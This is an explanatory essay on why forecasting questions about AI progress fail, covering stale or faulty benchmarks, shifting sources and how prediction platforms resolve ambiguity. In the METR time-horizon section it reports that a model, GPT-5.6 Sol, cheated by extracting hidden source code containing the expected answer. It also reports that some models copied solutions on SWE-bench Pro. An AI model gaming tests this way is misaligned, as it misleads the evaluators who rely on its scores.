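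Suppose someone had asked in July 2025 whether any model would score at least 75% on FrontierMath Tier 4 by 31 December 2026. Only 31 of the 50 original problems were sound. A model that solved all of those and got no credit for the others would score between 60% and 65% on the private set, depending on whether the two public problems were faulty. The maximum may have been higher, because a model can sometimes guess the intended meaning of a badly worded problem. But a forecaster who expected AI to master this kind of mathematics could easily have got the question wrong because of the faulty problems.

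On the corrected set, the question would have resolved Yes in June. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports 88% for Claude Fable 5 and says the correction generally raised scores but left the order of the models mostly unchanged. As with the Intelligence Index, a new version therefore matters less for a question about which model ranks first. Part of the rise from 38% to 88% also came from fixing the problems rather than from better models.

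Smaller repairs had already changed scores on the original set. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists a tenfold increase in the token budget in November 2025, which gave models much more room to reason. Two months later, Epoch fixed its grading of one problem and the wording of another, then adjusted the scores of models it had already tested. Each problem was worth 2.1 percentage points, so the two fixes could have raised a model's score from 29% to 33%. A question with a 30% threshold would then have resolved Yes without a new model.

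### A developer abandons the test

SWE-bench Verified was itself a corrected version of an older benchmark. Before releasing it in August 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers check each of 1,699 problems from the older benchmark, and kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on it because of the memorised solutions and faulty tests described earlier. In one problem, the hidden tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the task, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails.

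The record had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, and at that rate it would pass 90% within another year. But reaching 90% requires solving 450 of the 500 problems, and at least 82 are flawed, which leaves no more than 418. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If those 31 are among the 82, a model that solved them and every problem not known to be flawed would have 449, one short of 450.

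The benchmark's problems are still public after OpenAI's decision, so a question that accepts results from any independent tester can continue. A question on whether OpenAI will report a score of 85% would almost certainly resolve No, since OpenAI no longer reports scores on it.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, but retracted the recommendation less than five months later in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the retraction to 8 July. On the 731 public tasks, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's automated review marked 200 of the tasks as broken, and human engineers marked 249. OpenAI's final estimate was that about 30% were broken.

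If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It could have done so without cheating, because some of the tests accept incomplete work. But Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

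### The tasks are too easy to measure the model

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a scale without a fixed maximum. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the AI spends working.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It then runs the model on the tasks and fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures. With task length on a logarithmic scale, the curve has the form

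P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and k describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and k is 1, the model completes 50% of 8-hour tasks, 33% of 16-hour tasks and 80% of 2-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is then 2 hours.

The curve can extend past the longest task in the set, but when a model completes nearly every task, METR has few failures from which to locate the 50% point, and a handful of results can move it a long way. METR considered values above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had until November 2026. METR (2026) had already warned in January that its error bars, historically about a factor of two in each direction, were growing as the tasks became too easy.

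In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than with any public model it had tested in the same harness. On one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | At least 24 hours? | At least 100 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
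| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | No | No |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | Yes | No |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes | Yes |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, so a question that names this method would use 11.3 hours. A platform that followed the wording would then pay people based on that figure, even though METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. METR also believes that the prompts and exact task instructions affect how often a model cheats, so a small change in the setup could alter the result.

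METR published a new version on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that the best models, including Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months.

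At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2^(24/3.6), or about 100, in two years. If it starts at 40 hours, or one work week, METR would then need tasks of around 4,000 hours, roughly two years of one person's work. METR would struggle to pay people to complete many of those, so it would have to rely more on estimates of task length.

The new version also shows how much depends on the choice of tasks. METR asked models to design AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. In the January note, METR reported that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, so an 8-hour software horizon would correspond to 5 to 12 minutes of visual computer use. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI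 can do. If he is right, a Yes on "a one-month time horizon" would be weak evidence that AI can do a month of a researcher's job.

### The source moves or disappears

The ranking that LMSYS ran as Chatbot Arena later became LMArena and then Arena. A question from 2024 that refers to the LMSYS ranking is still fairly easy to resolve because the ranking continued, though it is a matter of luck whether the column the question specifies still exists.

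Tests from before the chatbot era have aged less well. Anthony's (2020) Metaculus question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, opened on 18 January 2020 and is due to close in 2200. An early copy, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, has a more ambitious title and lists four conditions, all of which a single unified system must meet.

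| Condition | Can anyone still test it? |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Only with a substitute, because the contest has ended |
| Score at least 90% on a Winograd schema test | Yes |
| Reach the 75th percentile on SAT mathematics from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | The exam, yes; the limit on training data, hardly ever |
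| Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Yes |

In a Turing test, judges talk to a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this is the hardest condition because it is the only one with an opponent. Now that the Loebner contest is gone, someone has to decide how long the conversations last and how skilled the judges are, and those choices largely determine how hard the test is.

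Winograd schemas are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader resolves using common sense. Their designers wanted a test that a program couldn't pass using statistics from large collections of text. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* reports that such statistics worked far better than the designers had expected. Anyone can still run the test, but passing it is weaker evidence of understanding than it first seemed.

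The SAT condition may have become harder to meet as models got better at mathematics. Developers now train models on a large part of the public web, which contains many old exams, and they rarely publish a full list of their training data. A model could therefore answer every question correctly and still fail the condition, or people outside the company could be unable to tell whether it passed.

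In February 2026, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick claimed that AI had met every condition except the Atari game, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. Even if he is right about each, his list doesn't show that any single system has met all three conditions. Meeting the Atari condition may now depend less on AI's abilities than on whether anyone sets up a test under these rules.

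The next table shows how the median forecast has changed. The first two rows come from Lifeboat's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023), and the rest come from saved copies of Metaculus pages.

| Date of forecast | Median date | Time left | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2051 | 31 years | Lifeboat |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | 2.5 years | Lifeboat |
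| 22 February 2025 | 21 October 2027 | 2.7 years | Metaculus |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 1.8 years | Metaculus |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 1.6 years | Metaculus |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 2.0 years | Anthony |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 10 months | Metaculus |

The large move before 2023 is plausibly a reaction to better language models. The later moves are harder to interpret. Between July 2023 and October 2025, the median shifted 21 months further into the future, although AI improved greatly in that time. Forecasters may have lowered their expectations of AI, or they may have realised that nobody was in a hurry to run the four tests.

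In the latest forecast, a quarter of the probability lies before 23 September 2026, more than a month before the date of the copy. Some users may just not have updated their forecasts, but predicting a past date can also be sensible. Under the early wording, the question resolves to the day when the developer or someone else first described the system in public, even if the decision that it qualifies comes much later.

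### How long the measurements lasted

| Measurement | Start | What went wrong | Time until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4, original set | July 2025 | Epoch AI corrected it in June 2026 | 11 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, both versions | July 2025 | Astra nearly reached the maximum in September 2026 | 14 months |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | OpenAI stopped reporting it in February 2026 | 18 months |
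| SWE-bench Pro, as OpenAI's recommendation | February 2026 | OpenAI retracted it in July 2026 | Under 5 months |
| METR's time horizon, before the November tasks | March 2025 | METR got no robust value for Sol in June 2026 | 15 months |

Something went wrong in all of these cases, so they make a typical measurement seem to fail faster than it does. Arena's ranking, for example, is still in use after two name changes. But the tests in the table were among the most respected of their time, and their problems were hard to see at the start.

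As a rough illustration, if half of all measurements become unusable within 14 months and the risk is the same every month, a measurement has a 95% chance of staying usable for the length of a one-month question. The chance falls to 74% for a six-month question, 55% for a one-year question and 17% for a three-year question.

### What each remedy gives up

A question writer can freeze the version by naming, for example, the original FrontierMath problems and the November 2025 token budget. The threshold then keeps its meaning, but the mistakes in the test remain. New results may also stop, as with old versions of the Intelligence Index. Only Epoch AI has all the private FrontierMath problems, and it may test new models only on the corrected set.

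A successor clause specifies what replaces a source that changes. A simple one could have three parts:

- If the publisher renames or moves the source, the new page counts.
- If the publisher corrects individual tasks, the corrected version counts from the day of its release.
- If the publisher replaces the test with a different one, the platform annuls the question.

Under this clause, the Arena question continues, and the 75% question on FrontierMath resolves Yes in June 2026. Some careful forecasters could reasonably complain about the FrontierMath result. A trader who had noticed the faulty problems and worked out that they kept scores below about 65% would have bet on No and lost when Epoch fixed the problems.

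A more generous clause could accept any replacement the publisher recommends, but it would have worked badly for SWE-bench. An 85% threshold, set when the record on Verified was 80.9%, would have moved to a test with longer and harder tasks. Less than five months later, the new test would also have lost its recommendation, with no successor.

A threshold can stay usable when a benchmark changes if it is set relative to another model's score. For example, the question could be whether any model will make at most half as many errors as GPT-5.2 on the same version of the benchmark. If GPT-5.2 scores 30% on the old version and 44% on the new one, the threshold rises from 65% to 72%. This requires the publisher to rerun an old model after every change, but publishers often rescore only the newest models, as Globaia found with version 5 of the Intelligence Index.

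Short deadlines avoid most of these problems, since few tests become unusable within a month. But many people want a forecast to tell them when AI will be able to do a given kind of work, and twelve monthly questions about the leading company don't show that. A platform can open a new question each quarter with the best test then available, though forecasts from different quarters will not be comparable.

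Continuous scales such as METR's time horizon and Epoch's index are better for long-running questions because their publishers can add harder tasks without restarting the scale. However, their error bars are wide, and scores can shift when the publisher changes the tasks or refits the data. A threshold should therefore be well away from current values. If a model's time horizon is 40 hours, a question about reaching 50 hours would depend mostly on measurement error, while reaching 400 hours would require more than three doublings.

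*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents a much harder test from Epoch AI, made up of 68 mathematical problems that nobody had solved by August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, software that checks every step of a proof, so there is no answer key that could contain errors. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%).

That leaves plenty of room for higher scores, but Tier 4 also began with a best score in single figures. The new test can also age if a mathematician or an AI publishes a proof of one of the 68 conjectures. Later models may be able to copy the proof, so the problem would no longer measure what it did in August. Other conjectures may stay open for decades, so a question about reaching 100% could resolve No even if AI had become far better at mathematics than any person.

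## What happens when the wording does not decide the answer?

Even when the measurement works, a question can remain open because events may take a form that its author didn't foresee. Somebody then has to choose between the strict wording and what the author wanted to know. In June 2026, disagreement over the word "permanent" held up a $345 million Polymarket market on peace with Iran. An interim agreement might not have been enough, according to Dina (2026) in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*.

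### Who decides on each platform

On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve public questions. According to Metaculus, they follow the written resolution criteria whenever possible and normally treat the background text only as context. If they can't reach a Yes or a No, they either resolve the question as Ambiguous or annul it. They choose Ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, for example because reports conflict. They annul the question if the facts are clear but the criteria don't cover them, or if an assumption behind the question has failed. Forecasters receive no score in either case.

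Metaculus staff can clarify a question while it is open, but they are reluctant to change its meaning once many people have forecast. They can also correct wrong resolutions. If a resolution source becomes defunct or inadequate, they try to find an equivalent unless the question forbids this, so a question about an AI ranking has a fallback even if its author did not include one.

Polymarket leaves most decisions to its users. The procedure that Polymarket describes has four steps:

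1. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750.
2. For two hours, anyone can dispute the proposal by posting the same amount. If nobody does, the outcome stands.
3. A first dispute leads to a new proposal. If someone disputes that one too, the decision passes to holders of the UMA cryptocurrency.
4. The holders debate the evidence for 24 to 48 hours and then vote for about two days.

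Voters can choose Yes, No, "too early" or an even split, according to Polymarket Guide's *What is UMA?*. A disputed market takes four to six days to resolve. Polymarket can publish a clarification for voters to consider, but the clarification cannot change the question's fundamental intent.

The bond discourages frivolous disputes, but also disputes by people with small stakes. According to Polymarket, a proposer who wins a vote gets their bond back plus half of the disputer's. If the same split applies to a successful disputer, a disputer could gain $375 or lose $750. Someone with no contracts in the market would need to be more than two-thirds sure of winning for a dispute to be worthwhile.

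Votes count in proportion to the UMA tokens a person holds. Shepstone (2026), in *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*, estimates that a majority of the tokens would have cost about $22 million in February 2026, when Polymarket held roughly $330 million of its users' money. In the disputed vote on the Ukrainian mineral deal, one holder controlled an estimated 25% of the votes. Voters can lose tokens by voting against the majority, so they have a reason to predict each other's votes as well as to find the right answer. On Polymarket's US platform, a staff team decides instead.

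Kalshi's staff decide the outcomes of its contracts. Under Kalshi's January 2025 rulebook, the exchange can start a review before it pays. A committee then has 24 hours to make a final decision. If nobody can determine whether the event met the payout condition, Kalshi sets the payouts. It may use the last traded price, so a contract last sold at 10 cents pays 10 cents to Yes holders and 90 cents to No holders. If Kalshi considers that price unfair, the committee chooses another split. Kalshi may also name a new resolution source after trading has begun if the old one disappears or changes significantly, which is important for contracts on AI rankings.

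Traders can't force Kalshi to start a review, and they have no independent body to appeal to. In January 2026, Kalshi wrongly resolved several contracts on how many games American football teams would win. It paid the affected traders in full after a newsletter's coverage of the mistake drew more than a million views, according to Shepstone. The Massachusetts attorney general has objected that Kalshi both writes a contract's rules and decides how it settles.

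Kalshi sometimes replaces discretion with a fixed rule. In March 2026, it amended its rulebook so that a contract about a person who dies can settle at the last price before the death, according to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*.

On Manifold, a question's creator normally resolves it and can choose "N/A", which cancels the trades. In the discussion *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, one trader argues that people should ask about unclear criteria before they bet instead of complaining afterwards. Another explains that traders who notice an ambiguity may stay silent because asking about it in public gives everyone else the chance to trade on the answer first.

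Metaculus tries to prevent such problems by having moderators edit questions before they open. The post *ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* reports that most vague questions need substantial editing and that many still resolve ambiguously. It also criticises the length of Metaculus's criteria, which makes questions slower to write and harder to understand.

| Platform | Who decides | If there is no clear answer |
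|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Administrators | Nobody receives a score |
| Polymarket, international | Users, then UMA holders | Voters can choose an even split |
| Kalshi | Staff, then a committee | Last traded price, or a split the committee considers fair |
| Manifold | The question's creator | The creator can cancel the trades |

### One halftime show, two payouts

In February 2026, Kalshi and Polymarket both had contracts on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform in the Super Bowl halftime show. She danced on stage during Bad Bunny's set, but it was unclear whether she was singing. Cohen (2026) reports a volume of more than $47.3 million for Kalshi's market on the show's performers and more than $10 million for Polymarket's contract in *Prop bet chaos as Kalshi calls Cardi B's Super Bowl cameo*.

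Kalshi's rules excluded people who danced or appeared on stage without singing or playing an instrument, according to the law firm Steptoe. Kalshi found Cardi B's case ambiguous and settled at the last prices before it paused trading, paying $0.26 for each Yes contract and $0.74 for each No contract. Polymarket's rules relied partly on a consensus of credible reporting, and most major outlets had described her as performing. Someone disputed the proposed Yes resolution, but Polymarket eventually paid Yes holders the full dollar, according to Shepstone.

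Both platforms had access to the same broadcast, so the difference came from their rules and how they applied them. Kalshi had to determine whether she sang, which the broadcast didn't settle. Polymarket could rely on news reports, whose content was much easier to establish, but this made the outcome depend on how loosely journalists use the word "perform".

A Kalshi trader who held Yes contracts complained to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and asked for about $3,700, the missing 74 cents on each of 5,000 contracts. According to Steptoe, the commission's chairman distanced the agency from the dispute, pointing out that the platforms write their own rulebooks.

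The split also shows the risk of treating contracts on two platforms as the same bet. Suppose a trader had bought Yes on Kalshi for 40 cents and No on Polymarket for 55 cents. If both platforms had given the same answer, whether Yes or No, the pair would have paid $1, a profit of 5 cents. Instead it paid 26 cents, a loss of 69 cents. A trader with the opposite pair would have received $1.74.

AI rankings invite the same mistake, because Kalshi and Polymarket offer similar-sounding contracts on the best model with different tie rules and checking times.

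### The letter or the intent

Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. Forecasters can read the text but can't know what its author had in mind. If staff resolved questions based on that unwritten intention, someone who had read the criteria carefully could get a bad score through no fault of their own.

The argument for following a question's intent is that a literal reading can give an absurd answer, such as counting a rescue of Ford as the nationalisation of an AI lab. A forecast of that outcome is of little use to someone who wants to know about AI policy. Reading questions literally also rewards people for finding loopholes instead of studying the subject.

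A sensible compromise is to follow clear wording even when the result is unfortunate, and to use intent only to choose between plausible readings of unclear wording. People can still disagree about whether the wording is clear, but the rule limits a judge's discretion. It also makes a short statement of intent in the question much more useful.

Shepstone describes two Polymarket cases that show how hard it is to predict which approach will prevail. In January 2026, a US military operation captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A market on a US invasion still resolved No because its detailed rules, which overrode the ordinary meaning of its title, required an operation intended to establish control over territory. In an earlier market, traders had bet on whether Donald Trump would say "China" at a cryptocurrency summit. He did, but Polymarket clarified afterwards that his remark didn't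 count, and the market resolved No.

Sometimes neither reading settles the answer. A Metaculus question asked whether Facebook would introduce a feature explaining its news feed recommendations before 2026. The question writer didn't know that Facebook had introduced one before the question opened, and the question resolved as Ambiguous. AI questions about the "first" system to do something can have the same problem, because an obscure earlier result may already meet the criteria.

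Private bets have no platform to rule on them. In 2016, Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of a cultured animal product for less than $100 by the end of 2021. As the deadline approached, it was unclear what "restaurant" and "regularly sells" meant. According to *types of specification problems in forecasting*, they had to bring in an arbiter, who also made the terms more precise. Choosing the arbiter in 2016 would have been better, because by 2021 each side could probably guess which candidates would favour its reading.

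### Which model counts

Defining one model can take a lot of text. A 2025 Polymarket contract with $872,000 in volume concerned whether OpenAI would make GPT-5 available to the general public by 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on 5 August. Its rules, which Struct reproduces, covered both the model's name and the kind of access.

| What OpenAI might have done | Would it have counted? |
|---|---|
| Release a product named GPT-5, or a variant such as ChatGPT-5o | Yes |
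| Open a public beta or a waitlist that anyone could join | Yes |
| Give access only to selected testers | No |
| Publish GPT-5's test results without releasing it | No |
| Release another model as GPT-4.5 | No |
| Release a successor to GPT-4 under an entirely new name | Yes, if people recognised it as one |

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, two days too late, so the last row of the table never mattered. That row could have caused a serious dispute, because the rules required an improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 without specifying who had to recognise it or how large it had to be.

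Names are easier to check, but the developer controls them. Under the same wording, a small, weak model would have counted if OpenAI had called it "GPT-5 mini", while a much better one called GPT-4.5 would not have. This is acceptable if the question is about a product launch, but a question about ability should use a test result instead of the name.

Questions need equally precise wording about access, because companies now release models in stages. "Released" could mean that selected customers have access, that anyone can pay to use the model, or that anyone can download the weights. The GPT-5 rules dealt with this well by counting an open waitlist as a release but not a closed beta. They would still have left some doubt about a model available to the public in only one country.

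A question can be ambiguous when a ranking lists variants of the same model separately. In Arena's October table, Claude Opus 4.6 was third at its high setting and seventh without it, so a question on whether "Claude Opus 4.6" would be in the top five could resolve either way. Counting a model's best entry would usually fix this, but a question about the product that most people use should specify the default setting instead.

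Fine-tunes (existing models that someone has trained further) raise the question of which company gets the credit. Abacus.AI built Smaug-Agentic from Moonshot's Kimi K3, so a win for Smaug-Agentic would have been partly Moonshot's achievement. Crediting the organisation named in the ranking is the simplest rule and avoids arguments about how much of the work each company did, but it lets a company take first place by slightly improving someone else's model.

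### Who certifies the result

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Both models solved five of the six problems and scored 35 of 42 points. The Olympiad's coordinators graded the solutions from Google's model, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its model's solutions.

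The next table applies invented wordings to these results as they stood when the companies announced them.

| Condition for a Yes | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The developer reports a gold-medal score | Yes | Yes |
| The Olympiad's coordinators confirm the score | Yes | No |
| A model open to the public achieves the score | No | No |
| An AI solves all six problems | No | No |
| An AI "wins a gold medal" | Unclear | Unclear |

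The last wording is the most natural but also the worst, because only students can win medals. A literal reader would answer No for both models, while most people who asked the question would have meant the score.

The grader matters because 35 points was exactly the threshold for gold that year. If a grader had taken off one point for a gap in a proof, the result would have been silver. OpenAI's graders knew the contest well, but the company had chosen them, and they didn't work under the Olympiad's official procedure. However, OpenAI published the proofs, so other mathematicians could check them. Someone interested in what AI could do had good reason to accept both results.

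For a contract with money at stake, official confirmation is safer because it leaves less to argue about. But it makes the answer depend on whether the organisers agree to grade AI solutions. If they refuse, the question would resolve No even if a model wrote six perfect proofs. A question writer can reduce this risk by naming a second body that may certify a result, such as a panel of former coordinators with no ties to the developer.

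### What ambiguity does to a price

A contract's price reflects expectations about the ruling as well as the event, as does a forecast of an expert panel's verdict. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening. If it happens, there is a 15% chance that the contract will wrongly resolve to No, while a wrong Yes is impossible. The fair price of a one-dollar Yes contract is then 0.60 × 0.85 = 0.51, 9 points below the probability of the event, even though the traders have made no mistake.

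Readers can reverse the calculation only if they know the error rates. Traders who have followed a platform's disputes may have a good idea of these rates, but a journalist who quotes the price usually won't.

Sometimes the price is an average of the probabilities of two different events and matches neither. Suppose everyone agrees on a 60% chance that a company will report a gold-medal score and a 20% chance that the Olympiad's coordinators will confirm one. If the criteria require only that an AI "achieves gold", and the platform is equally likely to adopt either reading, the price will be 40 cents. That is too low for the company's report and twice the correct figure for the coordinators' confirmation.

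The rule for unclear outcomes matters too. Suppose an event has a 5% chance and, independently, there is a 10% chance that the platform will be unable to decide. With an even split in such cases, the fair price is

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.095

or nearly twice the probability of the event. If the platform uses the last traded price x instead, then x = 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × x, which gives 0.05. Kalshi's method therefore distorts the forecast less in this example. Its weakness is that someone who expects an unclear outcome can try to move the last price, especially in a market with few orders. Kalshi's power to reject an unfair price is a partial safeguard.

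Unclear outcomes are more likely after a near miss than after an obvious failure, so they aren't independent of the event. The Cardi B contract, for example, would have been easy to settle if she hadn't appeared.

One way to separate the two uncertainties is to ask about the ruling directly. Metaculus (2022) asked whether its question about Russian troops in Kyiv would resolve ambiguously. The 28 forecasters put the chance at 50%, and the Kyiv question did resolve ambiguously. A reader who saw the forecasts for both questions would have known that the wording of the Kyiv question was a serious problem.

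### How often questions fail

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, measured how often questions fail when AI systems write and resolve them. The researchers work at FutureSearch, a company that builds AI research agents. Their system started with 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, and went through these steps:

1. An AI agent searched the web and proposed between one and seven rough questions for each text.
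2. Another agent added exact resolution criteria, which produced 14,073 drafts.
3. Separate agents rated each draft's quality, its clarity and whether another agent could resolve it. A draft had to receive the top rating on all three.
4. The system removed duplicates.

Only 1,499 questions, about 11% of the drafts, remained. They were due to resolve between 15 October and 31 December 2025. In January 2026, three agents based on Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answers. They disagreed on 131 questions (8.7%), and an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 acted as a tiebreaker.

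An expert forecaster then resolved a random sample of 100 questions by hand. The automatic answers were wrong in four cases. One Yes and one No should have been the opposite, and two questions that received answers should have been annulled. The system had correctly identified the only other question that needed annulment. In all three annulment cases, the necessary data were unavailable.

From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of the questions need annulment, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%. The estimate is slightly above three in 100 because they start by treating every possible rate as equally likely, which gives (3 + 1) / (100 + 2). They estimate the resolver's error rate the same way, at 4.9%, with an interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

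They compare the 3.9% with a historical annulment rate of about 8% on Metaculus and conclude that their questions match or exceed the quality of those written by people. The result is encouraging, but the comparison is weak because the interval includes 8% and the automated questions had to last only about three months. Many Metaculus questions stay open for years, which leaves more time for problems to arise. Other expert forecasters rated 12 of 149 questions (8.1%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. Some flawed questions evidently resolve without trouble because the problematic case never occurs.

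The study also offers little direct evidence about AI questions, since none of its twelve topic groups was about AI progress. The largest topics were regulation, US policy and the economy. Some of the difficulties its agents had would still arise with AI questions. The agents had trouble with web pages that require a click or a search form, which is how many leaderboards display their settings. They also struggled to confirm that something had not happened when nobody would have reported it, which would matter for a question on whether any model had reached a given score on an obscure test.

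The choice of resolver can bias how questions are resolved. The three Gemini agents would not have annulled any of the 1,499 questions, because they tended to accept search results without checking whether the criteria allowed those sources. All five automatic annulments came from Claude Opus 4.5. For one question about government grants, Gemini relied on the current page, while Opus 4.5 either determined that it couldn't verify the answer or found archived copies of the page from the right period, depending on its instructions.

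With help from AI, the expert took an average of 13 minutes to check each question by hand, which is within Metaculus's 15-minute limit. For a few questions with a lot of money at stake, a platform can easily spare that time, and the automated answers are more useful as a first proposal for a person to check.

Disputes seem to be rarer than annulments. Shepstone reports that about 98.5% of Polymarket's markets resolve without a vote of UMA holders, but gives no source. The remaining 1.5% doesn't measure how often wording is unclear, since people may dispute a correct answer or leave a wrong one alone because the bond is too expensive. It also counts a daily market on a sports result the same as the $345 million market on Iran, so the share of money in disputed markets could be much higher or lower.

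## One question drafted from start to finish

"Which company will have the best AI model at the end of June 2027?" has most of the faults that the earlier cases illustrate. Repairing it takes seven versions. Version 1 is the question as most people would ask it:

> Which company will have the best AI model at the end of June 2027?

### Who needs the answer

Version 1 leaves out what the answer will be used for. A buyer about to sign a contract with one AI provider needs to know which company sells the best model for the buyer's work. An investor cares more about which company will earn the most from AI, so a question about revenue or market share would be more useful. A policy analyst may want to know which company is furthest ahead, and by how much, including models that nobody outside the company can use.

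The draft question is for a business that will choose one AI provider in July 2027 for a year of office work and programming. Price matters too, but a business whose staff cost far more than its AI can reasonably compare quality first and then price.

### Two rankings out of three

The next step is to choose a measurement. Requiring several rankings to agree seems sensible, because a company then can't win through the weakness of just one. Version 2 does this:

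> Which company will lead at least two of these three rankings at the end of June 2027: Arena's text ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and the Epoch Capabilities Index?

On the October 2026 standings, this version has no winner, because Google led the first ranking, Anthropic the second and OpenAI the third. Such a result may not be rare. If three companies were equally likely to lead each ranking, independently of the others, a different company would lead each ranking 22% of the time. With four companies, this would happen 38% of the time.

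The answer could also change quickly. PYMNTS reported that Google claimed first place on the Intelligence Index for Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October. Google then led two of the three rankings and would have won. By mid-November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index, while IT之家 reported that Google was still first on Arena. The result would then have depended on Epoch's index. Google or Anthropic would have won by leading it, but if OpenAI led it, no company would have won.

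There are three obvious repairs:

| Repair | Answer on the October standings | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Allow "No clear leader" | No clear leader | Doesn't show which companies are close |
| Ask about each ranking separately | Google, Anthropic, OpenAI | Needs three sets of rules |
| Ask for the leader's margin | 18 points on Arena, 1 on the Intelligence Index, 2 on Epoch's index | The points mean different things |

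Separate questions suit the policy analyst, who can compare the answers. But separate forecasts don't show how likely the same company is to lead more than one ranking. If Google has a 40% chance of leading each of two rankings, its chance of leading both could be anything from 0% to 40%.

Asking for the margin distinguishes a narrow lead from a large one, but the question needs to specify which score to subtract from which. Kalshi's *CFTC Regulation 40.2(a) Notification* (2024) introduced a contract on "the difference" between OpenAI's and Google's best Arena scores without specifying this. In the October 2026 table in IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), Google had 1525 and OpenAI had no model in the top ten, so OpenAI's best score was at most 1494. With Kalshi's wording, a contract on a difference above 20 points would resolve Yes if only the size of the gap counted, and No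 if the difference meant OpenAI's score minus Google's.

For the buyer, one suitable ranking is simpler than three. The Intelligence Index covers office work and programming, while Arena's text ranking measures which answers people prefer in everyday chat. The idea of a margin will be useful again for ties. Version 3 is therefore:

> Which company will have the highest-scoring model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at the end of June 2027?

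### Models, settings and the moment of reading

Version 3 doesn't specify which of the index's entries count. It should exclude models that only selected testers can access, since a buyer can't use them. It should include open-weights models, which a buyer can download, and every effort setting on sale, since a buyer can choose any of them.

Raschka notes that Artificial Analysis's page for a model may show an estimated score while an independent evaluation is pending. The draft question excludes estimates. It accepts scores that include a fallback model's answers if the buyer can get both models from the same company.

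Naming the index also settles the harness. In AA-Briefcase, its test of long business projects, models can run code but have no internet access, and they get up to 500 turns per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A buyer with better software may get better results, but at least the index tests all companies' models under the same conditions. Version 4 adds these choices:

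> Which company will have the highest-scoring eligible model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at the end of June 2027? A model is eligible if any US business can buy access to it at a published price or download it, without an invitation or waitlist. Scores from any effort setting on sale count, including scores obtained with a fallback to another eligible model from the same company. Estimated scores do not count.

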